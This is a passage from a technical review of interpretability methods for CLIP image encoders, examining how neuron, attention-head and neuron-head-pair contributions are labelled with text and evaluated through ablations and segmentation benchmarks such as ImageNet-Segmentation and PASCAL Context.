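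They also compared second-order effects with indirect effects, which they measured by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and letting the later layers run as usual. For layer 9, accuracy was 29.6% after ablating the second-order effects and 52.3% after ablating the indirect effects. They attribute the difference to other parts of the network compensating for the missing neurons, so the indirect figure is the better estimate of the model's accuracy without those neurons.

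A single direction per neuron explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects and 11.0% in the indirect effects. Only that direction gets a text label, so more than half of the variance is unlabelled even for the second-order effects. Yet accuracy fell by a negligible amount when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every neuron's effect in a layer with its single direction, multiplied by a number that depends on the image.

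Both results can hold because errors in many neurons can partly cancel. Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 unit towards "dog" and 1 unit in a direction of their own, with all these directions perpendicular. Keeping only the "dog" part discards half of each neuron's squared length. In the sum, the "dog" parts add up to 100, but the discarded parts form a vector of length only 10. Accuracy also depends only on which class scores highest, so errors that don't change the top class don't affect it. It is fair to call these neurons one-dimensional when they are used together to classify ImageNet photographs, but the errors may not cancel when only one or a few neurons are used.

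Bu and Gandelsman ran the same kind of reconstruction on two CLIP-ResNet models:

| Reconstruction | RN50x16 accuracy | RN50x64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |

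The pairs score perfectly because, algebraically, each pair has only one direction available. The comparison with neurons is also uneven because, with 48 heads, the pairs describe an image using 48 numbers per neuron, while a single direction per neuron uses only one. Four numbers per neuron are enough to come within a point of the original.

Bu and Gandelsman take the loss of about 4 points as a sign that a neuron's first direction explains much less variance, but the ViT-B-32 results show that accuracy is a poor guide to variance. They also contrast CLIP-ResNet's neurons with those of CLIP-ViT, which they describe as one-dimensional. However, the CLIP-ResNet test was more severe, because its neurons make up the entire embedding, while the CLIP-ViT experiment replaced only the second-order effects of one layer and kept the rest of the embedding. The neurons in the two architectures may therefore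 be more alike than the accuracies suggest.

To test how many neuron-head pairs matter, Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions over 1,000 images. Keeping the top 20% and ablating the rest lowered accuracy by about 5 points. In RN50x16, that 20% is about 29,500 pairs, nearly ten times the number of neurons. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave an accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Some advantage is expected, because keeping 307 neurons means keeping 14,736 pairs in complete sets of 48, and a free choice of the same number of pairs can always do at least as well. But 38 points is a large margin, which suggests that a typical important neuron matters through only some of its heads.

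### Removing heads by their labels

None of these reconstructions tests whether the text labels are right. A better test is to remove the components with a certain label and see whether the model loses the corresponding ability and little else.

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated attention heads in CLIP and tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a landbird in front of water for a waterbird. The researchers read the TEXTSPAN labels, marked the heads that seemed to respond to locations, and ablated them. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The table also shows the background gap, which is the accuracy for a bird on its usual background minus the accuracy for the same type of bird on the other background.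 The gap is calculated from the group accuracies they report.

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Worst group, best of five random ablations | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Worst group, without location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Background gap for waterbirds, before and after | 22.6 → −1.1 | 26.9 → 14.3 | 32.6 → 19.0 |
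| Background gap for landbirds, before and after | 50.5 → 36.8 | 47.1 → 22.0 | 25.4 → 10.1 |

Judged by accuracy on the worst group, the labels worked well in ViT-L-14 and poorly in ViT-H-14. But the gaps shrank in all three models, and in ViT-H-14 they shrank by about as many points as the gap for waterbirds did in ViT-L-14. ViT-H-14 also mistakes many waterbirds for landbirds even in front of water, and removing location heads can't correct this. Its accuracy on that group was 69.8% before the ablation and 62.3% after it.

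Some of the improvement doesn't require labels, which makes the gains weaker evidence for the labels. Ablating ten random heads raised ViT-L-14's worst-group accuracy by 10 points in the best of five attempts. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) also improves CLIP's results on a range of tasks by ablating heads chosen by an automatic search that uses no text descriptions.

*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) objects that the method requires a person to annotate every head, and that the annotation doesn't show whether a head represents the background itself or its association with the bird. The paper reports finding internal states of both kinds in CLIP. Ablating those for the background alone caused a much steeper drop when the task was to recognise the background. A user who wants to remove the association but keep the ability to recognise water would have to distinguish the two kinds,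 and a label such as "Urban park greenery" doesn't show which kind a head is. The paper also criticises TEXTSPAN for describing heads with generic statements unrelated to the task.

### How many heads have a consistent label

Gandelsman and colleagues judged by eye whether a head's descriptions had a common theme. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, replaced this judgment with a Concept Consistency Score. They ran TEXTSPAN on the last four layers of six CLIP-ViT models and took five descriptions per head. ChatGPT, given five hand-labelled examples, proposed one concept for each head's list. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) then judged whether each description fitted the concept. The score is the number of descriptions, from 0 to 5, that all three accepted. One author checked 100 descriptions and agreed with the models at a Cohen's kappa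 above 0.8 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

The share of heads with a perfect score ranged from 16.7% to 32.8%. An earlier paper allows a comparison. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, had studied the same six models, also with TEXTSPAN and labels from ChatGPT, and had checked by hand how many heads had at least three descriptions that matched the label. Adding up the shares of heads with scores of 3, 4 and 5 gives the corresponding figure for 2025:

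| Model and training data | At least three match (2024, by hand) | At least three match (2025, by language models) | All five match (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

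For ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, the share rises from about one head in six to more than three in four. The two papers may have used different labels, in which case the number of "interpretable" heads depends heavily on who writes and checks the labels. Both papers conclude that larger models are more consistent. In the 2025 data, this holds for perfect scores among models trained on the same data, but with a threshold of three, OpenAI's ViT-L-14 ranks below both smaller OpenAI models.

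Madasu and colleagues tested whether consistent heads matter more by setting the attention weights of selected heads to zero. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, removing the heads with a score of 5 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, from 68.22% to 51.70%. Removing those with a score of 0 or 1 lowered it only to 65.38%, but this group was smaller, with four heads, going by the published shares, against ten. The pattern also did not always hold. In the ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, removing about six low-scoring heads lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.82% to 75.38%, while removing 13 high-scoring heads lowered it only to 78.91%.

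They also compared the high-scoring heads with equally many random ones, and again the high-scoring heads mattered more, but they don't mention choosing the random heads from the same layers. Six of the ten heads in OpenAI's ViT-B-16 are in the last layer, and late layers have the largest direct effects, so position may account for part of the difference.

In their most direct test of the labels, they removed heads according to the concept in each label. In a ViT-B-16, removing the location heads lowered accuracy at naming the country where a photograph was taken from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. The result was much weaker for objects. In a ViT-B-32, removing the object heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, and removing the location heads lowered it to 87.02%. Neither ViT-B-32 model reaches 87.6% on CIFAR-10 in the paper's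 main comparison, so a one-point difference deserves little weight.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) includes better controls, but for language models. It labels heads with an established variant of orthogonal matching pursuit that handles many inputs at once. Each round picks the word that best matches what is still unexplained across all inputs. To find heads for country names in Mistral-7B, the researchers allowed only country names as labels and ranked the heads by how much of their variance these labels could explain. Reversing the sign of the top eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably worsened answers that were countries and affected other answers less. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect in ten repetitions. The choice of labelling algorithm also mattered, since heads chosen with a simpler one-step method harmed both kinds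 of answer equally.

There are few outside checks of TEXTSPAN's individual labels. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites a separate analysis, based on the geometry of the heads' outputs, that also found letter-reading heads in the late layers, but it describes the roles of individual heads as still underexplored.

### Polysemantic neurons and pairs

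A consistent list of words can still be incomplete if the component also responds to something else. One neuron in ViT-B-32 responds to both cars and boats, and the first four words in its label are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Gandelsman and colleagues used such mixtures to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they collected words from the labels of the most relevant neurons, had a language model combine them into scene descriptions, and turned these into pictures with an image generator. An average of 22.7 in 100 pictures fooled CLIP for dog and deer, and between 5.3 and 8.0 for four other pairs. When the words were chosen by their similarity to the class direction, without using neurons, at most 5 in 100 pictures fooled it. The success rates are low, but this is one of the few experiments in which the labels helped predict behaviour that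 the class names alone didn't reveal.

Neuron-head pairs were meant to reduce the mixing. Bu and Gandelsman took the ten images with the largest contributions for each neuron and each pair, and measured how widely the images' CLIP embeddings scatter. They found far more pairs than neurons with tightly clustered images, but this is a raw count, and there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons. The ten images also came from a set of only 1,000, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even if a pair responds to a single class, most of its top ten images would have to come from other classes. Bu and Gandelsman say that pairs remain polysemantic.

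The labels of individual components in CLIP-ResNet vary in quality. Neuron 2384 responds to routers, but its first words are "kobe", "alfa" (with a minus sign) and "redmond". The first word for its pair with head 35 is "routers". Neuron 1300 and its pair with head 46 both respond to pictures of people, but the pair's first word is "cnn". The heads have the worst labels, with lists such as "salford", "jcpenney" and "chattanooga". Because the model has only 48 heads in its one attention layer, each head may have to represent many concepts.

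The best-known example is neuron 624, which responds to butterflies. Its largest contributions through head 21 come from pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman call this a sub-concept of the neuron, but the label for this neuron-head pair contains no word for clothing, and the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". To find more cases, they randomly chose six neurons from 30 whose directions were close to some English word. They used ChatGPT to compare each pair's top images with those of its neuron and classify whether the pair showed a sub-concept, then inspected about five of the 48 heads for each neuron by hand. This method found several sub-concepts for each of the six neurons, but Bu and Gandelsman report no control, such as asking ChatGPT the same question about random selections of a neuron's images.

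The label may lack a word for clothing because it describes only the pair's fixed vector. The top images depend on the number that multiplies this vector, which is large when the neuron is active at locations where the head attends. If head 21 attends to clothing, the pair will contribute most on butterfly shirts but add only "butterfly" to the embedding. In that case, even a longer list of words from matching pursuit would not reveal the restriction to clothing. This is a problem for a monitor that tracks the size of a pair's contribution, because an increase in a pair labelled "butterfly" could mean more butterflies or only more butterfly shirts.

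## Segmentation tests with one object per image

The first segmentation tests of CLIP's contributions used images with one main object, where polysemantic components should do little harm. They measure how well a map separates the object from its background when the user already knows what the object is.

### From token contributions to a mask

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues built their maps from the contributions of the image tokens. The initial map value at each location *i* is the inner product of the location's total contribution $c_i$ and the text vector $v_t$ of a description such as "An image of a dog".

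They then computed the same map for every class in ImageNet and subtracted the average of these maps, which they describe as a way to remove bias terms. With *K* classes, the value at location *i* is

$$h_i = c_i \cdot v_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_i \cdot v_k = c_i \cdot (v_t - \bar{v})$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average text vector. The subtraction therefore changes the question from "how well does this location match 'dog'?" to "how much better does it match 'dog' than the average class?" Suppose that there are only three classes and three locations:

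| Location | Dog | Cat | Car | Average | Dog minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Grass | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Parked car | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −2 |

Without the subtraction, the grass would get the highest value on the map for "dog", although it matches every class equally well.

The last step is to choose a cut-off and count every location with a value above it as part of the object. On their project page, Gandelsman and colleagues describe this cut-off as a fixed threshold.

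The same algebra can separate two things in one picture. Subtracting one description's map from another's is the same as scoring each location against the difference of the two text vectors. In the published examples, the areas that favour a description show what it mentions. Researchers can also map a single head's contributions. Head 13 of layer 22 in ViT-L-14 seems to respond to places, and in one picture its contributions towards "Photo taken in Paris, France" come from the tokens that show the Eiffel Tower. These examples suggest that the maps depend on the text as they should, but the researchers selected the examples, and the benchmark below hardly tests this dependence.

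### From neurons to a mask

The 2024 method for neurons starts from the single direction that best describes each neuron's second-order effects. To segment a dog, Gandelsman and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take the inner product of each neuron's direction with the text vector for "dog", and ignore its sign.
2. Keep the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 with the largest values. In ViT-B-32, this is about 2% of the 9,216 neurons in these layers.
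3. Average the activations of the 200 neurons at each location.
4. Rescale the averages so that they run from 0 to 1, and count every location above 0.5 as dog.

The first step ignores the sign of the inner product because the sign alone doesn't show whether a neuron pushes the embedding towards "dog" when it is active. The neuron's direction is a principal component, which describes the data equally well if it points the opposite way. However, this step also selects neurons that push the embedding away from "dog", and their activations count in favour of "dog". If one of these neurons responds to water, it will make water look more like part of the dog.

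The third step uses neurons' activations rather than their contributions to the embedding. A neuron contributes only where a later head attends, but the map includes its activation everywhere. This departs from second-order effects, which depend on attention weights. But it may help segmentation, since a neuron that responds to fur can be active all over a dog even if the heads attend only to its face.

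The rescaling makes the mask sensitive to extreme values. If the averages at four locations are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2, they become 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and two locations count as dog. If the last average is 4.2 instead, the values become 0, 0.08, 0.15 and 1, and only one location counts as dog. The highest value also always becomes 1, so the method marks something as dog even in a picture without a dog. That doesn't matter on this benchmark, where the object is always present.

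### Results on ImageNet-Segmentation

Both papers used ImageNet-Segmentation, which contains 4,276 images from ImageNet's validation set. Annotators marked the pixels of the object in each image, and all other pixels count as background, so the mIoU is an average over two classes.

The other methods in the comparison also produce heatmaps. Raw attention uses the weight the class token gives each image token, and rollout combines attention weights across layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs. Partial LRP is a variant of this method. GradCAM weights internal feature maps by the gradient of the score, which measures how strongly the score reacts to small changes in them. Chefer and colleagues' method, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combines attention with relevance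 and gradients.

| Method | Pixel accuracy, 2023 | mIoU, 2023 | mAP, 2023 | Pixel accuracy, 2024 | mIoU, 2024 | mAP, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 52.81 | 33.57 | 54.37 | 62.9 | 35.8 | 68.5 |
| Partial LRP | 61.49 | 40.71 | 72.29 | 55.0 | 35.5 | 66.9 |
| Rollout | 60.63 | 40.64 | 74.47 | 61.8 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 | 67.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 |
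| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Token contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Neurons | – | – | – | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |

Scores from 2023 and 2024 shouldn't be compared with each other, because the experiments used different models. The 2024 experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B-32. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used ViT-B-16, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, all trained on LAION-2B, and didn't specify which one produced the segmentation results. The setting affects even the older methods' scores. Raw attention's mIoU was 6 points higher in the 2024 paper, and LRP's pixel accuracy was 10 points higher. Neurons improved the mIoU by 0.9 points on the same model, whereas comparing the 2023 score of 54.50 with the 2024 score of 59.0 would suggest an improvement of 4.5 points.

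Token contributions did better than the older methods both times, leading the next best by 7.0 points of mIoU in 2023 and 8.3 points in 2024. Subtracting the average map may account for some of this lead. The subtraction can't help raw attention or rollout, because their maps are the same for every class and subtracting the average would leave nothing.

The gain from neurons is small but probably not just noise. If the difference between the two methods varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error over 4,276 images is about 0.2 points. The choice of settings is a bigger concern, because Gandelsman and colleagues report results only for 200 neurons, layers 8 to 10 and a cut-off of 0.5. The gain could disappear with 100 neurons or a cut-off of 0.4. Gandelsman and colleagues also observe that token contributions tend to highlight the most distinctive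 parts of an object, while the neuron maps cover more of it. This wider coverage is consistent with the neuron maps using activations without attention weights, and it would raise the mIoU even if the 200 neurons were no more specific to the class.

### A map that ignores the class name

Zhao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) that raw attention and rollout don't depend on the text, so raw attention gives the same map whether the user types "dog" or "zebra". Yet in 2024 raw attention reached an mIoU of 49.8% and an mAP of 80.0%, slightly better than Chefer and colleagues' method, which does use the class. A method can do fairly well on this benchmark by finding whatever stands out in the picture.

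This follows from the design of the test, in which the user supplies the correct class and most pictures show one dominant object. The method doesn't have to determine what the picture shows, reject absent classes, or find the boundary between two labelled objects. Knowing the class can still help, for example when a person is standing next to the dog, because highlighting the person then counts as an error. But the 8.3 points that separate token contributions from raw attention can't all be credited to the class name, because a better map of what stands out would also close part of the gap.

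The cut-off may matter too. Token contributions lead raw attention by 8.3 points in mIoU but only 4.1 in mAP, which needs no cut-off. Zhao and colleagues report that attention in CLIP is extremely sparse, with a few locations getting nearly all the weight. Such a map may rank a dog's pixels above the background and still produce a mask with holes in it. Some of the lead could therefore come from smoother maps, which are easier to turn into masks, but the evidence is weak because the two scores aren't on the same scale.

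Three simple controls would settle much of this:

- **A wrong class name.** If the map for "zebra" finds the dog almost as well as the map for "dog", the method is mostly detecting what stands out.
- **Random neurons.** If 200 random neurons from layers 8 to 10 reached an mIoU of 55%, choosing them by class would account for only 4 of the 59 points.
- **A fixed oval in the middle of every picture.** Photographers tend to centre their subject, so even this might score well.

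Neither paper reports any of these controls for segmentation. The 2024 paper did use random neurons as a control when generating pictures to fool CLIP. With words taken from 100 random neurons, at most 1.3% of the pictures fooled CLIP on average, far fewer than with the selected neurons. This supports selecting neurons by their directions, but the same control could turn out very differently for segmentation, where many unrelated neurons may be active on the main object.

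Neither segmentation method uses the text labels from TEXTSPAN or matching pursuit, so even a perfect score on this test would be little evidence that those labels are accurate. The token maps add up all heads, regardless of what they respond to. The neuron maps compare each neuron's direction directly with the class name, without using the list of words that researchers use to describe the neuron. A neuron with a nonsensical published label can still be among the 200 chosen for "dog" and help to locate a dog in the image.

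### Image encoders other than CLIP

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the token maps to vision transformers that have no text encoder. The first of two obstacles was that many of these models have a more complicated structure than CLIP-ViT, such as attention within windows or merging of patches, so deriving the split by hand for each would be tedious. Their algorithm instead works backwards from the output through the recorded computation, dividing every linear operation into a sum and stopping when it reaches a non-linear one.

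The second obstacle is that the contributions don't lie in CLIP's joint embedding space, so there is no text vector to compare them with. Balasubramanian and colleagues train a linear map $f_i$ for each component, which carries its contribution $c_i$ into that space. (The index *i* now stands for a component, not a location.) The loss is

$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \| f_i^\top f_i - I \|$$

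averaged over images, where $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's own embedding of the same image. The first part makes the translated contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's. The second part keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection. Without it, a map could shrink the direction in which a component varies most and stretch a minor one, so that a head for shape would look like a head for texture after translation.

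The translation can be checked on DeiT, a model trained to classify ImageNet images. DeiT has its own vector for each ImageNet class, so TEXTSPAN can label its components without CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the ten classes chosen for a component were the same with and without translation. A single shared map did worse, at 8%, and separate maps without the second part of the loss reached 15.5%. Some of the remaining labels were nearly right, but translation clearly makes the labels for individual components much less reliable.

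The segmentation results, on images of ImageNet classes, are nevertheless similar to those for CLIP:

| Encoder | mIoU, token contributions | mIoU, Chefer and colleagues | mIoU, GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 52.91 | 47.85 | 46.25 |
| DINO | 48.63 | 45.41 | 43.09 |
| MaxViT | 42.37 | – | 17.05 |
| Swin | 43.38 | – | 23.60 |

Token contributions also locate the object for DINO, which was trained without captions or class labels, so this kind of localisation doesn't require CLIP's training on text. They beat Chefer and colleagues' method by 5.1 points for DeiT and 3.2 for DINO, smaller leads than the one for CLIP in 2023. There is no result for raw attention, the strongest of the older methods on ViT-B-32.

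The large leads over GradCAM on MaxViT and Swin should not count as evidence, because GradCAM's reported mIoUs are too low for its pixel accuracies. With two classes, the mIoU is at least half the pixel accuracy. The union in each IoU is at most the whole image, so the two IoUs add up to at least the pixel accuracy. GradCAM's pixel accuracy is 47.32% on MaxViT and 59.73% on Swin, so its mIoU should be at least 23.7% and 29.9%. Either the two scores cover different sets of pixels or something went wrong in the evaluation.

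### Grad-ECLIP and tests of faithfulness

Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP to show which parts of an image influence its match with a text. For a vision transformer, it normally uses only the last attention layer. Let $o$ be that layer's output at the class token, $a_{i,c}$ channel *c* of the vector that location *i* supplies to the layer's weighted average (its value vector), and $S$ the cosine similarity with the text. The map is

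$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, a_{i,c}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a weight for the location.

This is close to a token contribution, although it is derived differently. The expression inside the ReLU would be exactly the score of location *i*'s contribution through the attention layer if only a fixed matrix followed that layer, $S$ were a plain inner product and $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight. Unlike the direct contribution, the gradient also includes the effects of the last MLP and the normalisation that follows, at least for small changes. The ReLU discards locations that lower the match with the text. Grad-ECLIP also covers only one layer, while the token maps sum over all of them.

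Zhao and colleagues also choose $\lambda_i$ differently. Because attention in CLIP is so sparse, they replace the attention weights with the similarities used to compute those weights, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If three locations have similarities of 8, 6 and 2, ordinary attention gives them weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. The rescaled weights are 1, 0.67 and 0, so the second location counts for much more. However, the map's values no longer add up to the model's score, so the map isn't an exact account of how CLIP reached that score.

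The main test of Grad-ECLIP has two parts, neither of which uses masks drawn by people. The deletion test removes pixels from an image in the order given by the heatmap, 0.5% of the image at a time, and records how fast CLIP's accuracy falls over 100 steps. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and records how fast accuracy rises. A map that ranks the important pixels first should do well on both. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, with ViT-B/16, Grad-ECLIP had the best combined score. Without the weights $\lambda_i$ it did slightly worse, but still better than the other methods. The comparison didn't include token contributions, so it doesn't show whether they are more faithful than Grad-ECLIP.

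A map can be a good segmentation mask without being a good explanation. CLIPSurgery, one of the methods tested, gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, which is ideal for segmentation because every pixel of the object counts equally. It performed about as well as Grad-ECLIP in the insertion test but poorly in the deletion test, because its map doesn't indicate which of the object's pixels to remove first.

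The two aims can conflict. If CLIP recognises a dog by its face, and the face takes up a quarter of the dog's pixels, a map that marks only the face accurately shows what CLIP uses but has an IoU of 0.25 with the whole dog. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the map for "banana" highlights the yellow areas in a photograph and the curved outline in a pencil sketch. An annotator would mark the whole fruit in both.

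Zhao and colleagues also criticise methods that compare the features at each location with the text, because CLIP may not use those features in its final output. This objection applies to the neuron maps, which include activations at locations that no later head attends to, but largely not to token contributions, which are parts of the embedding itself. Gandelsman and colleagues ran no deletion or insertion tests on either kind of map, so the higher mIoU of the neuron maps is evidence that they cover objects better, but not that they explain CLIP better.

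## Segmentation tests with many classes per image

On ImageNet-Segmentation, the user names the one object in the picture. Most segmentation benchmarks supply a fixed list of class names, few of which apply to any given picture, and require one label for every pixel. The maps for "dog", "cat" and "grass" compete for each pixel, so a method can't succeed just by highlighting whatever stands out. Bu and Gandelsman tested neuron-head pairs on PASCAL Context, which labels whole scenes with 59 classes.

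### From neuron-head pairs to pixel labels

Their method makes one map for each class name:

1. Record the activation of every last-layer neuron at every location. In RN50x16 this gives 3,072 maps of 12 by 12 locations.
2. For each of the 48 heads, take the inner product of the text vector with the head's contribution from each location. This gives 48 maps that show where each head's output matches the class name.
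3. Rank all neuron-head pairs by the cosine similarity between the pair's fixed direction and the text vector, and keep the top *k*. The ranking is the same for every image.
4. For each pair kept, multiply the neuron's activation map by the head's similarity map, location by location, and add up the products.

Let $Z_i^n$ be the activation of neuron *n* at location *i*, and let $S_i^h = \alpha_i^h\, z_i W^h \cdot v$ be the score of head *h* there for a text vector *v*. If $(n_r, h_r)$ is the pair in place *r* of the ranking, the value of the map is

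$$\hat{L}_i = \sum_{r=1}^{k} Z_i^{n_r}\, S_i^{h_r}$$

Each location then gets the class whose map has the highest value there, which is the usual rule in this kind of segmentation.

An example image has four locations, with a dog at the top left, a cat at the top right, grass at the bottom left and sky at the bottom right. The class name is "dog" and *k* is 2. Neuron 1 responds to fur, so it fires on the cat as strongly as on the dog.

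| | Dog | Cat | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, activation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Head A, score for "dog" | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Product | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2, activation | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Head B, score for "dog" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum of products** | **16** | **1** | **1** | **0** |
| Neuron maps alone | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Head maps alone | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

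The neuron maps alone are brightest on the cat. The head maps highlight the dog but also give the grass a fairly high value. Multiplying the maps almost removes both errors, though it suppresses the cat only because the heads distinguish it from a dog. If head A also scored 3 on the cat, the cat's total would be 9. Bu and Gandelsman show a photograph of a dog and a cat in which the neuron maps for "dog" focus on the cat, the head maps contain misleading negative values, and the products reduce both problems.

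The method multiplies the neuron's activation by the score of the whole head, to which all 3,072 neurons contribute. It uses the pair's own direction only to decide which neurons to multiply with which heads. These products are therefore different from the pairs' contributions to the embedding. A pair's own score at a location is $\alpha_i^h\, z_{i,n}\, W^{n,h} \cdot v$, which counts only what neuron *n* sends through head *h*. Only benchmark scores can justify the map, because the exactness of the embedding's split doesn't extend to these products.

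### Results on PASCAL Context

Bu and Gandelsman resized each image so that its shorter side was 512 pixels, then moved a 384 by 384 pixel window across it in steps of 192 pixels and segmented each window. A 512 by 683 pixel image needs six overlapping windows. They used the class names without a template.

| Method | Encoder | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron maps alone | RN50x16 | 16.5% |
| Self-self attention | RN50x16 | 22.2% |
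| MaskCLIP | RN50x16 | 22.8% |
| Head maps alone | RN50x16 | 24.7% |
| Neuron and head maps multiplied | RN50x16 | 26.2% |
| SC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 40.1% |

They ran the two competing methods themselves on RN50x16 with the same windows, and took the SC-CLIP figure from the SC-CLIP paper. The full method scores 3.4 points higher than MaskCLIP, which is the 15% relative improvement they report in their introduction.

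More than half of that lead is already there when the head maps work alone. The comparison is informative because MaskCLIP's map is closely related to them. Apart from bias terms and a division by length, MaskCLIP scores a location by $\sum_h z_i W^h \cdot v$, which is the sum of the head scores without the attention weights $\alpha_i^h$. Much of the step from 22.8% to 24.7% therefore probably comes from keeping the weights that CLIP itself uses. Within a single head, the weight multiplies the scores of all classes at a location equally and can't change which class wins. It matters because it lets some heads count for more than others at that location. (The variant with head maps alone also counts each head as often as it occurs among the top *k* pairs, which may account for part of the difference.)

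Adding the neuron maps raises the score by another 1.5 points. This part of the result depends on multiplying neurons with heads, and Bu and Gandelsman do not estimate how much it would vary with a different sample of images.

### Why 20,000 pairs do better than 100

The result of 26.2% uses the top 20,000 pairs for each class, or 13.6% of the 147,456 pairs in RN50x16. With *k* = 100, the mIoU is only 20.0%, below both MaskCLIP and self-self attention.

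This is the opposite of what we would expect if the method worked because its pairs represent the class. The top 100 pairs for "dog" are those whose directions are closest to the word, and Bu and Gandelsman report that the similarity falls drastically as *k* grows. They say that a smaller *k* should intuitively do better.

Selecting 20,000 pairs per class is a loose criterion. With 59 classes, the method makes 1.18 million selections from 147,456 pairs, so each pair is selected for eight classes on average. Each class uses an average of about 417 neurons per head. Even a random draw of 20,000 pairs would include all but about three of the 3,072 neurons. If the pairs pointed in random directions in RN50x16's 768-dimensional embedding space, a cosine similarity of about 0.04 would put a pair in the top 13.6%. The real pairs are not random, but being in the top 20,000 is still very weak evidence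 of what a pair represents.

One possible reason why a large *k* helps is that it brings the maps of different classes to a similar scale, which has nothing to do with meaning. Scale matters because each location goes to the class with the highest value. If *k* is 1, and the neuron chosen for "dog" peaks at an activation of 2 while the one for "grass" peaks at 20, parts of the dog may be labeled "grass". Sums over thousands of neurons differ much less in scale, and Bu and Gandelsman observe that the maps become more similar in range, but also noisier, as *k* grows. Rescaling each class's map before comparing them, with *k* still at 100, would test this explanation. Bu and Gandelsman suggest that better ways of setting thresholds would probably improve the method.

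Regrouping the formula suggests another test. If $N_h$ is the set of neurons chosen together with head *h*, then

$$\hat{L}_i = \sum_h S_i^h \sum_{n \in N_h} Z_i^n$$

so each head's score gets multiplied by the total activation of the neurons chosen with it. With all 147,456 pairs, that total would be the same for every head and every class, and within a window the winning class at each location would be the one with the highest sum of head scores. No selection would remain. Bu and Gandelsman tried ten values of *k* from 1 to 25,000 but not the full set, and they didn't try 20,000 random pairs. They also don't mention a separate set of images for choosing *k*, so the best value may owe something to luck.

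The 1.5 points that the neuron maps add are still some evidence that the selection carries information about the classes. If the selected neurons' total activation at a location varied across classes and heads only with the number of neurons each head gets, multiplying by it would hardly change which class wins. But the information seems to lie in weak tendencies across thousands of pairs, and a person who wants to know why the method labelled a patch of carpet as "dog" can't read 20,000 labels to find out. The method also doesn't use the word lists from matching pursuit, and neither did the neuron maps of 2024. The segmentation result therefore supports the neuron-head split as a source of useful features much more than it supports the text labels.

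### Methods that rewrite attention

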